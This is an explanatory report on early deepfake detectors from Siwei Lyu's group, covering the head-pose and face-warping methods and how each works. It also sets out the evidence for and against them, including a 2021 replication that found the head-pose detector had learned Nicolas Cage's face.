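# Siwei Lyu's early deepfake detectors: inconsistent head poses and face-warping artifacts

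## What flaws in 2018 deepfakes did the two papers set out to detect?

A deepfake is a video, picture or recording in which a deep neural network has created or altered a person's likeness. The name comes from a Reddit account that began posting pornographic face swaps in late 2017. In *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, written testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Siwei Lyu (2019) listed three kinds of video that the word had come to cover. Head puppetry uses one person's movements to animate a synthetic copy of another person's head. Lip-synching alters only the mouth. Face swapping replaces the face in an existing video with a synthetic version of someone else's face but keeps the original expression.

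Lyu is a computer scientist who works on digital media forensics, the detection of tampering in images, video and sound. In 2018 he ran a computer vision laboratory at the University at Albany, which is part of New York's state university system. That November he and two colleagues, Xin Yang and Yuezun Li, posted two papers on detecting face swaps. In *Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses*, Yang, Li and Lyu (2018) compared two estimates of where a head is pointing, one from the whole face and one from its centre. In *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts*, Li and Lyu (2018) looked for the detail lost when software stretches a small synthetic face over a larger picture. The head-pose paper appeared at ICASSP 2019, a signal-processing conference, and the face-warping paper at a media forensics workshop at CVPR 2019, a computer-vision conference.

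Both detectors depend on how people made face swaps at the time. The software followed a fixed sequence of steps, two of which tended to leave errors.

### The face-swap pipeline

The papers use "source" and "target" inconsistently, so in this report "target" means the person in the original video and "donor" means the person whose face is inserted into it.

Several free programs, among them FakeApp, faceswap and DeepFaceLab, implemented much the same method. The clearest account of it comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Celeb-DF*, a later paper from the same group. For each frame of the video, the software does the following:

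1. A face detector finds the target's face.
2. A second program marks the facial landmarks, standard points such as the eye corners, the tip of the nose and the line of the jaw.
3. The software computes an affine warp, a transformation that scales, rotates, shears and shifts an image. It picks the warp (call it M) that brings the central landmarks as close as possible to a set of standard positions, so that every face ends up upright and the same size.
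4. It crops the aligned face to a small square. In the head-pose paper this is 64 by 64 pixels.
5. A neural network turns the crop into a synthetic face of the donor with the target's expression.
6. The inverse warp, M⁻¹, carries the synthetic face back to the position, angle and size of the target's face.
7. A mask trims it. In the group's own fakes the mask was a polygon running from the eyebrows to the bottom of the mouth.
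8. The software smooths the boundary between the new face and the old frame.

Step 5 uses an auto-encoder, in which an encoder network compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder network rebuilds the face from it. The software uses one encoder for everyone in the training set and a separate decoder for each person. It trains the encoder and each person's decoder together on pictures of that person, adjusting both to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and rebuilt faces. Because the encoder is shared, the code comes to represent what faces have in common, such as expression, while each decoder supplies one person's looks. To swap faces, the software encodes the target's face and decodes it with the donor's decoder.

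(Li and Lyu describe the generator as a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network learns to fool another. The difference hardly matters here. Both detectors need only a network that puts out a small face of fixed size.)

The head-pose detector exploits a weakness of step 5. In training, the software only compares a rebuilt face with a picture of the same person. It has no correct answer for a swapped face, so nothing forces the donor's eyes, nose and mouth to land exactly where the target's were. People's faces also differ in their proportions. Step 7 makes the mismatch measurable because the mask keeps only the centre of the synthetic face and leaves the target's jaw and outer contour unchanged. The finished frame therefore combines synthetic features with a real outline. Yang and colleagues note that a viewer may not see the error. They proposed estimating the head pose,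 meaning the rotation and position of the head relative to the camera, from both sets of landmarks and checking whether the two estimates agree.

The face-warping detector exploits step 6. Generating large faces takes more computing power and time, so the programs of 2018 generated faces at one small size and stretched them to fit. If the target's face is 200 pixels wide in the frame, a 64-pixel synthetic face must be enlarged about threefold in each direction, so each generated pixel becomes roughly ten. The software fills in the extra pixels by interpolation, which produces smooth skin without pores or fine hairs, while the forehead, ears and neck keep the detail that the camera recorded. Li and Lyu call this a resolution inconsistency. Their account implies that the cue should weaken as the face in the frame gets closer in size to the one the network produces.

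### Three kinds of cue

Li and colleagues sort deepfake detectors into three groups. The first uses physical or physiological cues, which are signs in the video that a real body, or a real head in front of a real camera, would not produce. The second uses signal-level cues, which are traces that processing leaves in the pixels. The third is data-driven, meaning that designers train a neural network to separate many real and fake videos without specifying a flaw in advance. An early example is MesoNet, a small network that Darius Afchar and colleagues published in 2018.

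The head-pose detector uses a physical cue, and the face-warping detector uses a signal-level one. Li and Lyu's face-warping detector is a neural network trained on pictures, like MesoNet, but they train it to recognise one flaw that they chose beforehand.

A designer who chooses the flaw beforehand can say why the detector called a video fake. Lyu returned to this point in Scientific American's *Deepfakes and the New AI-Generated Fake Media Creation-Detection Arms Race* (2020), where he complained that the winners of a large detection contest offered little insight beyond "black box" classification. But a forger who reads the paper also learns what to fix. This had already happened to the group once, a few months before the two November papers.

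### The eye-blinking detector

In June 2018, Li, Chang and Lyu's *In Ictu Oculi* used a physiological cue, the absence of blinking, to detect deepfakes. A healthy adult blinks every 2 to 10 seconds, and each blink lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. The paper estimates that a photograph taken at a random moment has about a 7.5% chance of catching a blink. Closed eyes are even less common in online photos because people seldom publish portraits that show them. A face-swap network trained on such photos has few examples of closed eyes to learn from, so it rarely generates them.

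The detector cuts out the eye region of each frame and passes the sequence to a neural network that retains information from earlier frames and classifies the eye as open or closed. A program then counts the blinks. It found 34.1 blinks a minute in 49 real videos, but only 3.4 in 49 face swaps made from them. The real figure is high for a resting adult, which Li and colleagues attribute to their use of interviews and presentations.

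The tenfold gap between the average blink rates of real and fake videos is not enough to classify a single clip. The paper suggests ten blinks a minute as a normal rate and reports that every fake fell below it. But the clips ran for about ten seconds, so a real person who blinked once would have a rate of six a minute and fall below it too. The paper gives only the average for the real videos, so readers can't tell how many did.

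The more serious weakness was that the flaw was easy to remove. The missing blinks came from the choice of training pictures, so a forger could add photographs with closed eyes, or train on video frames, without changing the rest of the software. Lyu described this remedy himself in a 2018 essay for general readers, *Detecting ‘Deepfake’ Videos in the Blink of an Eye*. It was already in use. In October 2018 WIRED reported, in an article reprinted as Brandknew's *These New Tricks Can Outsmart Deepfake Videos—for Now*, that within a few weeks of posting the draft the group received anonymous emails with links to YouTube deepfakes whose subjects blinked more normally.

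### How long would the flaws last?

In his 2018 essay, Lyu called the blink detector "not a permanent solution, because technology will improve", and compared the contest between forgers and detectors to a game of chess. He told WIRED, "We are trying to raise the bar," by which he meant only making a convincing fake slower and harder to produce.

In June 2019, Lyu presented the two November papers to general readers in The Conversation's *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them*. He wrote that the latest deepfakes had adapted to the blink detector, but that the new papers relied on flaws that "can't be fixed easily by the fakers". His reason was that deepfake programs could not yet build a face in three dimensions. They drew a flat picture and then rotated, resized and distorted it to fit the head, which caused both the misalignment and the traces in the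 pixels.

The argument is partly convincing, because replacing the training photographs is quick, whereas removing the warp means rebuilding the method. But the two flaws are not equally hard to remove. Li and Lyu attribute the small synthetic face to limited computing resources and production time, and both limits ease as hardware improves. A forger can reduce that flaw by using a bigger network, without any new idea. The group did this itself within a year, when it generated faces of 256 by 256 pixels for Celeb-DF. The landmark mismatch looks harder to fix, since a larger picture does not by itself put the donor's mouth in the right place.

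Lyu gave no date by which either cue would fail. The closest he came was the word "yet" in his remark about three-dimensional faces. In the same essay, he described detection as an arms race. He was more pessimistic when he testified before Congress that September, saying that attackers seemed to have the upper hand because they can adjust their software whenever somebody publishes a new detection method. He expected no single technique to be enough and recommended combining physiological cues, traces of the synthesis process and data-driven networks. He also said that the best detectors had shown promising accuracy on benchmark datasets, but that nobody had yet established how well they performed on real-life deepfakes.

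### AUC and the UADFV videos

Both papers report their results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". A detector scores each item, with higher scores meaning "more likely fake". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a detector that scores every fake higher than every real item gets 100%.

Suppose a detector gives three real videos the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three fakes the scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Of the nine possible pairs of a fake and a real video, the fake scores higher in eight. The exception is the fake at 0.4 paired with the real video at 0.6. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 89%.

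The AUC measures only how well the detector ranks the videos. Anyone who uses the detector must still choose a cut-off, and in this example a cut-off of 0.5 gets only four of the six videos right. The AUC also doesn't depend on how rare fakes are. On a platform where nearly every upload is genuine, even a low rate of false alarms would make them far outnumber the true ones.

The blink paper reports an AUC of 99% for telling closed eyes from open ones, not for detecting deepfakes. The test videos contained 32 blinks in all.

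The two November papers measure AUC over either frames or whole videos. A frame-level AUC treats each frame as a separate item, while a video-level AUC first combines the frame scores into one score per video. Yang and colleagues take the mean over all frames. Li and Lyu take the mean of the highest-scoring third because, they argue, changes of lighting, head movements and objects in front of the face make some frames hard to judge. If six frames score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the first rule gives the video about 0.52 and the second gives it 0.85. The second rule suits a flaw that appears only occasionally, but it also raises the score of a real video with a few odd frames. Both rules even out errors in single frames, so a video-level figure from one paper can't be fairly compared with a frame-level figure from another.

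The two papers share a test set, UADFV, which contains 49 real YouTube videos and 49 face swaps that the group made from them with FakeApp. The set dates from the blink study. Each video shows one person and lasts about 11 seconds, typically at 294 by 500 pixels. Together the videos contain 32,752 frames.

The UADFV dataset is small and uniform. One group made every fake in it with one program, FakeApp, so a high score on UADFV is evidence that a detector works on FakeApp's output from early 2018, and much weaker evidence that it works on anything else. The dataset's 32,752 frames also amount to far fewer independent tests, because neighbouring frames of an 11-second clip are nearly identical, and a detector that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next.

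## How does the head-pose detector work, and does its cue exist?

The head-pose detector works on one frame at a time. It estimates the head pose once from the whole face and once from the central region, and treats a large disagreement between the two estimates as evidence of a face swap.

### From landmarks to head poses

Yang and colleagues locate 68 facial landmarks with dlib, a free software library. Seventeen follow the jaw, and the other 51 lie on the brows, eyes, nose and mouth. The detector drops the 12 points around the eyes and 18 of the 20 on the lips, which move when a person blinks or talks. This leaves 21 central landmarks on the brows, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The whole-face set adds the 17 on the jaw.

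To get a pose from flat points, the software compares them with a three-dimensional model of an average face, which comes from a toolkit called OpenFace2. Suppose a landmark has coordinates (U, V, W) on the model. If the head turns by a rotation matrix R and shifts by a vector t, the landmark's position relative to the camera is

(X, Y, Z) = R(U, V, W) + t

and a simple camera records it in the picture at

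x = f·X/Z + a, y = f·Y/Z + b

where f is the focal length in pixels and (a, b) is the optical centre. Dividing by Z, the depth, makes distant things look small.

The software has the landmarks' positions in the picture and must estimate the rotation R and the shift t. It projects the model's landmarks into the picture and searches for the R and t that minimise the sum, over all the landmarks in the set, of the squared distance between the projected point and the detected one. The search uses the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which starts from a rough guess and improves it step by step.

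Yang and colleagues can't determine the camera's settings from a single picture, so they use the image width as the focal length and the image centre as the optical centre, and ignore lens distortion. The average face is also only an approximation of each person's face.

Running the search on each set of landmarks gives a whole-face pose (Rₐ, tₐ) and a central pose (R_c, t_c). To check that the two differ in fakes, Yang and colleagues reduced each pose to the direction the head points. They then compared the directions by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. For real images, the distances ran up to about 0.02, or an angle of about 11.5 degrees. Most fakes fell between 0.02 and 0.08, where the upper end is an angle of about 23 degrees.

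Those are large angles. If two estimates of the same real head can differ by 11 degrees, the measurement is rough to begin with.

The proposed cause of the disagreement is much smaller. Yang and colleagues compared the 51 inner landmarks in 795 pairs of images, each made up of the face that went into the network and the face that came out. Landmarks moved 1.54 pixels on average (standard deviation 0.92) on a face 64 pixels wide. That is 2.4% of the width, or about 5 pixels once the software has stretched the face to 200 pixels. The paper doesn't report how much the landmark software's output varies between two pictures of an unaltered face, so some of the 1.54 pixels may be measurement error.

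### The classifier and its original results

The final step is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns from labelled examples. It treats each example as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement and finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. Yang and colleagues used a version that allows curved boundaries. Its input is 12 numbers per frame: the nine entries of Rₐ − R_c and the three of tₐ − t_c, all rescaled to a common range.

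They trained the detector on 21,694 frames from 35 real and 35 fake UADFV videos, and tested it on 11,058 frames from the other 14 real and 14 fake ones. The AUC was 89.0% by frame and 97.4% by video. The test videos form only 196 pairs of one real and one fake video, so 97.4% means the detector rated the real video as more likely to be fake in about five pairs.

Yang and colleagues also tried simpler inputs. In the paper's text, they attribute some of the frame-level scores to the wrong inputs, so the figures below follow the paper's table.

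| What the SVM compares between the two poses | AUC by frame | AUC by video |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the head | 73.8% | 88.8% |
| Rotation, as a three-number vector | 79.8% | 89.8% |
| Rotation, as a matrix | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Direction and position | 84.0% | 94.9% |
| Rotation vector and position | 86.6% | 95.4% |
| Rotation matrix and position | 89.0% | 97.4% |

Adding position (the shift t) to direction alone raises the frame-level AUC by ten points. Yang and colleagues attribute this gain to the fuller description of the pose, but a less flattering explanation emerged in 2021.

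The other test set came from the Media Forensics programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *2018 MediFor Challenge*, by Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, describes the programme as developing automatic ways to assess the integrity of images and video, with the standards agency NIST as evaluator. Yang and colleagues took 241 real and 252 fake images from one of the programme's challenges and got an AUC of 84.3%. They blamed the lower score on blur in the synthetic faces, which makes landmarks hard to place.

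### Do the pose estimates measure what they should?

Kevin Lutz and Robert Bassett of the Naval Postgraduate School set out to build new detectors on the same principle. They first tried to reproduce the head-pose paper, which by then had nearly 200 citations. In *DeepFake Detection with Inconsistent Head Poses* (2021), they concluded that the earlier paper's merits were "dramatically overstated". They identified four assumptions behind the method and argued that all four fail.

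The method assumes that altering the inner face moves the inner landmarks and leaves the jaw landmarks roughly in place. But dlib, the landmark software, starts with a rough guess at all 68 landmarks and adjusts them together over several rounds by comparing the brightness of pairs of pixels. Those pixels can be anywhere on the face, so two pixels on the chin can affect where dlib puts the nose. It also learned only from real faces, and its designers wanted it to produce a plausible face even when sunglasses or hair hide part of one. When Lutz and Bassett ran it on a joke photograph of George Bush with a tiny face inside a normal head, it drew the jaw line well inside the real jaw.

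This is a serious problem for a method that looks for implausible faces, because the landmark software tends to correct them before the detector can measure them. But a single grotesque picture shows only that the jaw landmarks can follow the features, not how far they move when the features are a pixel or two out of place.

The next assumption is that the estimated poses are accurate, but Lutz and Bassett found that the estimation can fail outright. The camera equations depend only on the ratios X/Z and Y/Z, so reversing the signs of X, Y and Z leaves the picture unchanged (−3/−60 equals 3/60). No rotation exactly reverses all three coordinates of a solid object, but one comes close for facial landmarks because they lie nearly in a plane. Two poses therefore fit the picture well, although one would have the camera seeing the features through the back of the head. A search that improves its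 guess in small steps can get stuck on that absurd pose.

At least one of the two poses was back to front in 96% of the UADFV training frames. Both were back to front in 63% of frames, and exactly one was in 33%.

Frames with exactly one flipped pose matter most because the SVM uses the difference between the two poses, which is very large in these frames. In UADFV, 78% of these frames were fake, compared with 38% of the rest. The SVM could therefore perform well by detecting when the pose software had failed in only one of the two estimates. A flip also reverses the sign of the depth in t, which may be why adding position helped so much in the original comparison.

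The same pattern was weaker in the DARPA images, where 64% of the frames with one flipped pose were fake, compared with 39% of the others. The pattern was absent from four newer datasets. Lutz and Bassett don't know why it arose in UADFV, but they suspect that some faces, including Nicolas Cage's, are more prone to the error than others.

### A detector of Nicolas Cage

Cage is the donor in every fake in UADFV, so a classifier trained on that dataset can succeed by learning what he looks like. The method assumes that a person's identity has no effect on the verdict. Lutz and Bassett ran Yang and colleagues' own trained model on 111 authentic pictures, 56 of Cage and 55 of other celebrities. The model reliably rated the pictures of Cage as fake.

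The 12 head-pose numbers can identify a person, probably because the detector estimates pose using a model of an average face. If a man's chin is longer than the model's, the jaw landmarks will shift the whole-face pose in the same direction in every picture of him, real or fake. The difference between the two poses then partly describes the shape of his face.

A second experiment supports this without relying on Cage. Lutz and Bassett took frames from the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a large collection made for a 2020 contest, and arranged them so that each person appeared only in real frames or only in fake ones. The AUC was 18 points higher when the training and test sets contained the same people than when they had nobody in common, in which case it was about chance. They warn that such a detector could misclassify new people whose faces resemble the fakes in its training data, and that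 the resemblance might depend on age, race or sex.

Their finding that every fake in the test has the same face undermines the original scores the most. The flipped poses are a bug that a programmer can fix, but no software change can correct this flaw in the test.

### Retests on other datasets

The last and central assumption is that head poses differ between real and fake images at all. Lutz and Bassett couldn't reproduce the separation in cosine distance on any dataset they tried, with or without a correction for flipped poses. They also looked at the 12 underlying quantities one by one (three angles and three coordinates for each of the two poses) on four newer datasets and found no separation in those either.

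They did reproduce the main result, an AUC of about 98% on UADFV, both with the original trained model and with one they trained themselves. They don't say whether this is by frame or by video, but it is close to the original video-level figure. Correcting the flipped poses cut the AUC to 88%. Even that is not good evidence for the cue, since the corrected detector can still recognise Cage. They also matched the DARPA result, but set those images aside because there were fewer than 500 of them, many nearly identical.

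The four newer datasets were FaceForensics++, which contains videos altered by several methods; Google's Deep Fake Detection Dataset, made with 28 actors; the DeepFake Detection Challenge; and Celeb-DF. Lutz and Bassett used equal numbers of real and fake frames and, where possible, kept the people in the test frames out of the training frames.

| Test set | Original model, trained on UADFV | Retrained | Retrained with corrected poses |
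|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| Google's dataset | 46% | 47% | 28% |
| DeepFake Detection Challenge | 54% | 45% | 45% |
| Celeb-DF | 50% | 58% | 59% |

Nearly all of these are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The exception, 28%, is much worse than guessing and means the detector usually gave real frames the higher score. Google's actors appear in both real and fake videos, so Lutz and Bassett couldn't separate the people and divided the videos by scene instead. They think the detector again learned the actors' faces, and that correct poses made this easier by describing each face more precisely. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and with only 372 test frames the 28% could easily have come out differently.

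The retrained models' results are more informative because they show whether the detector only needed examples from the new dataset. After training on up to 6,392 frames from that dataset, it still reached no more than 63%.

Something like the head-pose cue probably exists, since the software of 2018 had no means of preventing a mismatch and Yang and colleagues measured a shift. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that comparing two head poses reveals it. An error of a pixel or two is easily lost among the landmark software's corrections, the guessed camera settings and the ordinary differences between people's faces. Better landmarks and a 3D model fitted to each person might recover the cue, and Lutz and Bassett's experiments don't rule that out.

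Yang, Li and Lyu don't appear to have published a reply. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the field, still describes their method among the detectors that look for artifacts.

### Later detectors based on pose and geometry

Researchers who kept working with facial geometry mostly switched from comparing two poses within a frame to following the face over time. In *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of Deepfakes Detection through Precise Geometric Features*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2021) call the head-pose detector's hand-picked features "less discriminative" and note that landmarks jitter between frames even when the face is almost still. Their system predicts each landmark's movement by tracking the small patch of image around it, then averages the prediction with the newly detected position. One neural network receives the 68 smoothed positions and another receives the changes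 between frames. Together, the networks reached an AUC of 99.9% on FaceForensics++, but lost about four points on heavily compressed video. The system's cue is unnatural movement, which arises because face-swap software generates each frame separately.

The evidence that head pose itself can expose fakes is less convincing. In *Head Pose Estimation Patterns as Deepfake Detectors* (2023), Becattini, Bisogni and colleagues reduced each video to three head angles tracked over time and gave it the label of the most similar sequence in the training set. With a pose estimator called FSA-Net, this method averaged 86% accuracy across the four kinds of fake in FaceForensics++. With two other estimators, its accuracy was only 45% to 59%. One of those, SynergyNet, estimates head pose more accurately than FSA-Net, with an average error on everyday pictures of about 2.6 degrees compared with 5.1.

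A better pose estimator did not improve detection, though it should have if fakes really had the wrong head pose. This suggests that FSA-Net was responding to something else in the image. FSA-Net estimates pose from the whole image, without landmarks, so traces of the forgery could well affect its estimates.

The closest thing to a successor is a detector for lip-sync fakes. When people talk, their heads move slightly in time with their lips. Many lip-sync programs generate the lips from the audio but take the head movement from another source, so the two no longer match. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one network on crops of the lips and another on the paths of 468 facial landmarks, over five frames at a time. Training pulls the two networks' outputs together for real videos and pushes them apart for fakes. The detector was 97.9% accurate on a public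 set of lip-sync fakes. Its accuracy fell to 74.8% without the landmark paths and to 53.5% without the lips.

She and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, look for two parts of a head that don't belong together, but they compare movements and let a network learn what a normal match looks like. Their detector does worse when the speaker keeps still, looks down for long or has a covered face. They report an AUC of 91.9% on the face swaps in Celeb-DF, although they trained the detector only on lip-sync fakes. That result needs checking, because the error rates printed beside it imply an accuracy of at least 95.7%, while the paper gives 92.8%.

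A later detector still uses head pose, but only as a minor feature. In *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling*, Benhama, Allili and Hamadene (2026) describe each frame by 68 measurements that a person can understand, such as skin texture, colour balance and compression traces. Fourteen are geometric, and two of those are the head's yaw (its turn to the left or right) and pitch (its tilt up or down). The method does not compare two pose estimates within a frame, because it makes only one.

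In *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (November 2026), Collins, Li and colleagues start with a large neural network that turns each picture into a long list of numbers, which they treat as a point in space. They train it on matching real and fake frames to keep the two points apart, so that the step from one to the other captures the forgery. "Geometric" in the title refers to these points, not faces, and the method takes nothing from the head-pose cue. Collins and colleagues do use UADFV, from the 2018 work, as one of 17 test sets. They compare nine detectors on it, all of which score between 97% and 99% without having been trained on it.

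## How does the face-warping detector learn without seeing a deepfake?

Li and Lyu trained the face-warping detector, called FWA in benchmarks, without deepfakes. They took real photographs and used ordinary image processing to add the one flaw they wanted the detector to find. Yang and colleagues had trained the head-pose detector on fakes that all showed Nicolas Cage's face.

### The missing detail

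A picture 64 pixels wide can show at most 32 alternations of light and dark from one side to the other, because each alternation needs two pixels. A camera that records a face across 200 pixels can capture up to 100. Stretching the 64-pixel face to 200 pixels can't restore the finer detail, which the real skin around it still has. (Lens blur and compression remove some fine detail from the real skin too, so the contrast in an actual video is smaller than these numbers suggest.)

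Investigators were looking for traces of enlargement long before deepfakes. The best-known method comes from *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling* (Popescu and Farid, 2005). Suppose three neighbouring pixels have brightness 10, 20 and 40, and a program enlarges the row by inserting the average between each pair. The row becomes 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, in which every second value is the mean of its neighbours. Other enlargements and rotations leave other repeating patterns. Popescu and Farid's software estimates how likely each pixel is to be a weighted sum of the pixels around it, then searches these estimates for a repeating pattern, which reveals the transformation.

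Compression easily hides that rhythm. Bunk, Bappy and colleagues (2017) report in *Detection and Localization of Image Forgeries using Resampling Features and Deep Learning* that the method becomes unreliable on JPEG pictures saved at quality 95 or lower, because JPEG works in small square blocks that leave a regular pattern of their own.

Li and Lyu cite compression as one reason for not using these older detectors. The other is that they are usually designed to recover the exact transformation from a whole image, whereas detecting a deepfake only requires finding that the face has been transformed and its surroundings haven't.

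The contrast is somewhat overstated. Popescu and Farid designed their method to work on any part of an image, and Bunk and colleagues detected enlargement in patches of 64 by 64 pixels with an AUC of 92%. Bunk and colleagues also describe an older technique that detects enlargement even under heavy JPEG compression. Li and Lyu report no test of these methods on face swaps, so it isn't clear that these methods would have failed. The main novelty of the face-warping paper was its training data.

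### How to make a simulated fake

A simulated fake is a real photograph with a deepfake's flaw added. Li and Lyu's program copies the face-swap pipeline but leaves out the neural network that generates the new face:

1. It finds the face and its landmarks with dlib and computes the affine warp that brings the face upright.
2. It produces the aligned face at several sizes and picks one at random.
3. It blurs that face with a 5 by 5 Gaussian kernel.
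4. It warps the blurred face back to its original position and size.
5. It varies the shape of the pasted area, keeping either the whole warped face or only a polygon from the eyebrows to the bottom of the mouth.
6. It varies the brightness, contrast, distortion and sharpness, for real and simulated pictures alike.
7. It crops the face together with some of its surroundings and resizes the crop to 224 by 224 pixels.

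The blur in step 3 replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 5 × 5 square of pixels centred on it, giving the nearest pixels the most weight. Li and Lyu don't give the weights, but a common choice along each row is 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, all divided by 16. Suppose an image has stripes one pixel wide that alternate between brightness 0 and 100. The average centred on a dark stripe is (4 × 100 + 4 × 100)/16 = 50, and the average centred on a bright one is (100 + 6 × 100 + 100)/16 = 50. The blur therefore removes the stripes, but it leaves gradual changes, such as the shading of a cheek, almost unchanged.

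The random size in step 2 determines how coarse the damage looks. If the face is 200 pixels wide in the photograph and the program shrinks it to 64, a blur five pixels wide covers about 16 pixels after the program enlarges the face to its original size. If the program shrinks it only to 128, the blur covers about 8. The training set therefore includes both mild and severe losses of detail.

Varying the sharpness probably matters more than its place in a list of routine adjustments suggests, because many genuine photographs are soft all over. If every real training picture were crisp, the network could do well by flagging any soft face, and it would then raise false alarms on photos from cheap cameras. Li and Lyu want it to detect a difference between the face and its surroundings.

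That is also why the crop in step 7 is wider than the face. The program draws the smallest rectangle that holds the landmarks, excluding those on the outline of the cheeks, and extends it by a random amount, up to an eighth of its width on each side and a fifth of its height at the top and bottom. Resizing the crop interpolates its pixels again, but it affects the face and the surroundings equally, so some of the difference between them should remain. The paper doesn't test whether the network compares the two areas. A simple test would have been to blur whole photographs and see whether the scores stayed low.

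The network is trained without any deepfakes, but its designers had already seen many. The polygon in step 5 has the same shape as the mask the group used for its own fakes, so the training method reflects some knowledge of the UADFV test videos.

### Converting half of each batch

Li and Lyu collected 24,442 face photographs from the internet. The program trains the network in batches of 64, turning a random half of each batch into simulated fakes just before the network processes it. Over 20 passes through the collection, a typical photograph appears about ten times unaltered and ten times as a fake, with a newly chosen size, shape and colouring each time. Fakes made in advance would have repeated the same alterations on every pass.

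Li and Lyu justify this by the variety it adds. An arguably greater benefit is that the same photograph appears under both labels, so the person's identity, the lighting and the background are almost no help in predicting the label. A network trained this way can't succeed by learning to recognize a particular person, such as Nicolas Cage.

The method also saves computing time. Li and Lyu put the training of a deepfake model at roughly 72 hours, while blurring and warping a photograph needs no training at all. Korshunov and Marcel (2018), in *DeepFakes*, needed much less time per model, about 4 hours on one graphics processor for 64-pixel faces and about 12 for 128-pixel faces. But they trained both models for each of 16 pairs of people, which took at least 256 hours in total and covered only 32 faces.

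Other researchers can't rerun the training exactly. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 15 detectors under equal conditions in *DeepfakeBench*, but the official code for the later version of FWA included neither the training program nor the program that makes the fakes. They wrote their own, with seven face scales from 0.2 to 0.8. When they plotted how the trained network represented different pictures, the simulated fakes lay apart from those made by actual face-manipulation software. Yan and colleagues, who include Lyu, consider this an advantage because it widens the range of forgeries the network learns. It could also mean that the simulated fakes are not very good imitations.

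### Four networks and their scores on UADFV

The detector is a convolutional neural network. It passes small filters over a picture, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a texture, and combines the responses over many layers. Li and Lyu trained four standard designs, VGG16, ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152. The number in each name is the number of layers, and the ResNets have shortcuts that carry information past some of them. After the first round of training, Li and Lyu trained each network further on the pictures it had misjudged. To score a face, the detector scores ten slightly different crops of it and averages the results.

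They tested all four on the whole of UADFV, since none of it had gone into the training.

| Network | AUC by frame | AUC by video |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| ResNet50 | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| ResNet101 | 95.4% | 99.1% |
| ResNet152 | 93.8% | 97.8% |

ResNet50 scored 97.4%, compared with 89.0% by frame for the head-pose detector. ResNet50's score is also better evidence because the head-pose detector, unlike ResNet50, had trained on other videos from the same set.

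Li and Lyu attribute VGG16's poor performance to its lack of shortcuts. But they also trained VGG16 from scratch, whereas the ResNets started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of shortcuts from the effect of pretraining. Yan and colleagues later found that pretraining improved the Xception network by about 10% on one deepfake dataset, though it helped a ResNet less.

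The ranking of the three ResNets means little. ResNet50 scores highest on individual frames and ResNet101 on whole videos. The 49 real and 49 fake videos form 2,401 real-fake pairs, so the gap between 98.7% and 99.1% is a difference of about ten pairs.

The paper's table comparing FWA with other detectors mistakenly lists VGG16's video-level score, 84.5%, in a column of frame-level scores. The correct frame-level score, 83.3%, would put VGG16 below Meso4, a version of MesoNet that scored 84.3%, instead of just above it. The ResNet figures are correct.

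### DeepfakeTIMIT and the effect of resolution

DeepfakeTIMIT, a dataset made by another group, is a more demanding test than UADFV. Korshunov and Marcel, of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, published it in December 2018. They chose 16 pairs of similar-looking people from an existing collection of videos, in which volunteers face the camera and recite short phrases, and swapped the faces within each pair in both directions. They did this at two quality levels, producing 320 low-quality videos with synthetic faces of 64 by 64 pixels and 320 high-quality ones with faces of 128 by 128.

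ResNet50 scored 99.9% on the low-quality half and 93.2% on the high-quality half. VGG16 fell from 84.6% to 57.4%, which is not much better than guessing.

The proposed mechanism predicts a drop, because a 128-pixel face needs enlarging only 1.6 times to cover 200 pixels, half as much as a 64-pixel face, so less detail is missing. But Korshunov and Marcel changed more than the face size. For the high-quality half, they also used twice as many training frames and steps, blended the faces by a different method and matched the lighting.

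Detectors that don't target warping also did worse on the high-quality half. In the comparison that Li and colleagues published with Celeb-DF, Meso4 fell from 87.8% to 68.4%, a much bigger loss than ResNet50's. Korshunov and Marcel's best detector, which uses 129 measures of image quality, had an equal error rate (the rate at which false alarms and misses are equally common) of 3.3% on the low-quality half and 9.0% on the high-quality half. Blurriness is one of those measures, so the result is compatible with Li and Lyu's account, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. A clean test would change only the size of the synthetic face.

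### Is the cue general?

Li and Lyu claim that warping artifacts occur generally in deepfakes from different sources, which should make their detector more robust than one trained on a particular program's output. The scores partly support this. Two groups made the test sets with two programs, and the detector had trained on neither. Li and Lyu also tried it on several deepfakes anonymous users had posted to YouTube, but they show the scores for only one.

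All of this evidence concerns one technique, in which the software generates a small square face and warps it into the frame. FakeApp and the program behind DeepfakeTIMIT both work this way. The cue should therefore appear in other fakes made with this technique, whoever is in the video, but there's no reason to expect it in fakes made without the warp.

Even within the technique, larger synthetic faces weaken the cue. A program that generates 256-pixel faces has to shrink them to fit a 200-pixel space, so the result may not be missing any detail. Li and colleagues describe their own 256-pixel fakes as "less affected by resizing and rotation operations".

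The cue depends on the ratio between the width of the synthetic face and the width of the face in the video, so it doesn't disappear at any fixed resolution. In a close-up where the face is 1,000 pixels wide, a 256-pixel synthetic face still needs enlarging about four times. If a website shrinks a video until the face is 64 pixels wide, the real skin loses its extra detail and the contrast largely disappears, even if the original fake was crude. Li and Lyu said they still had to test the effect of repeated video compression, which also removes fine detail.

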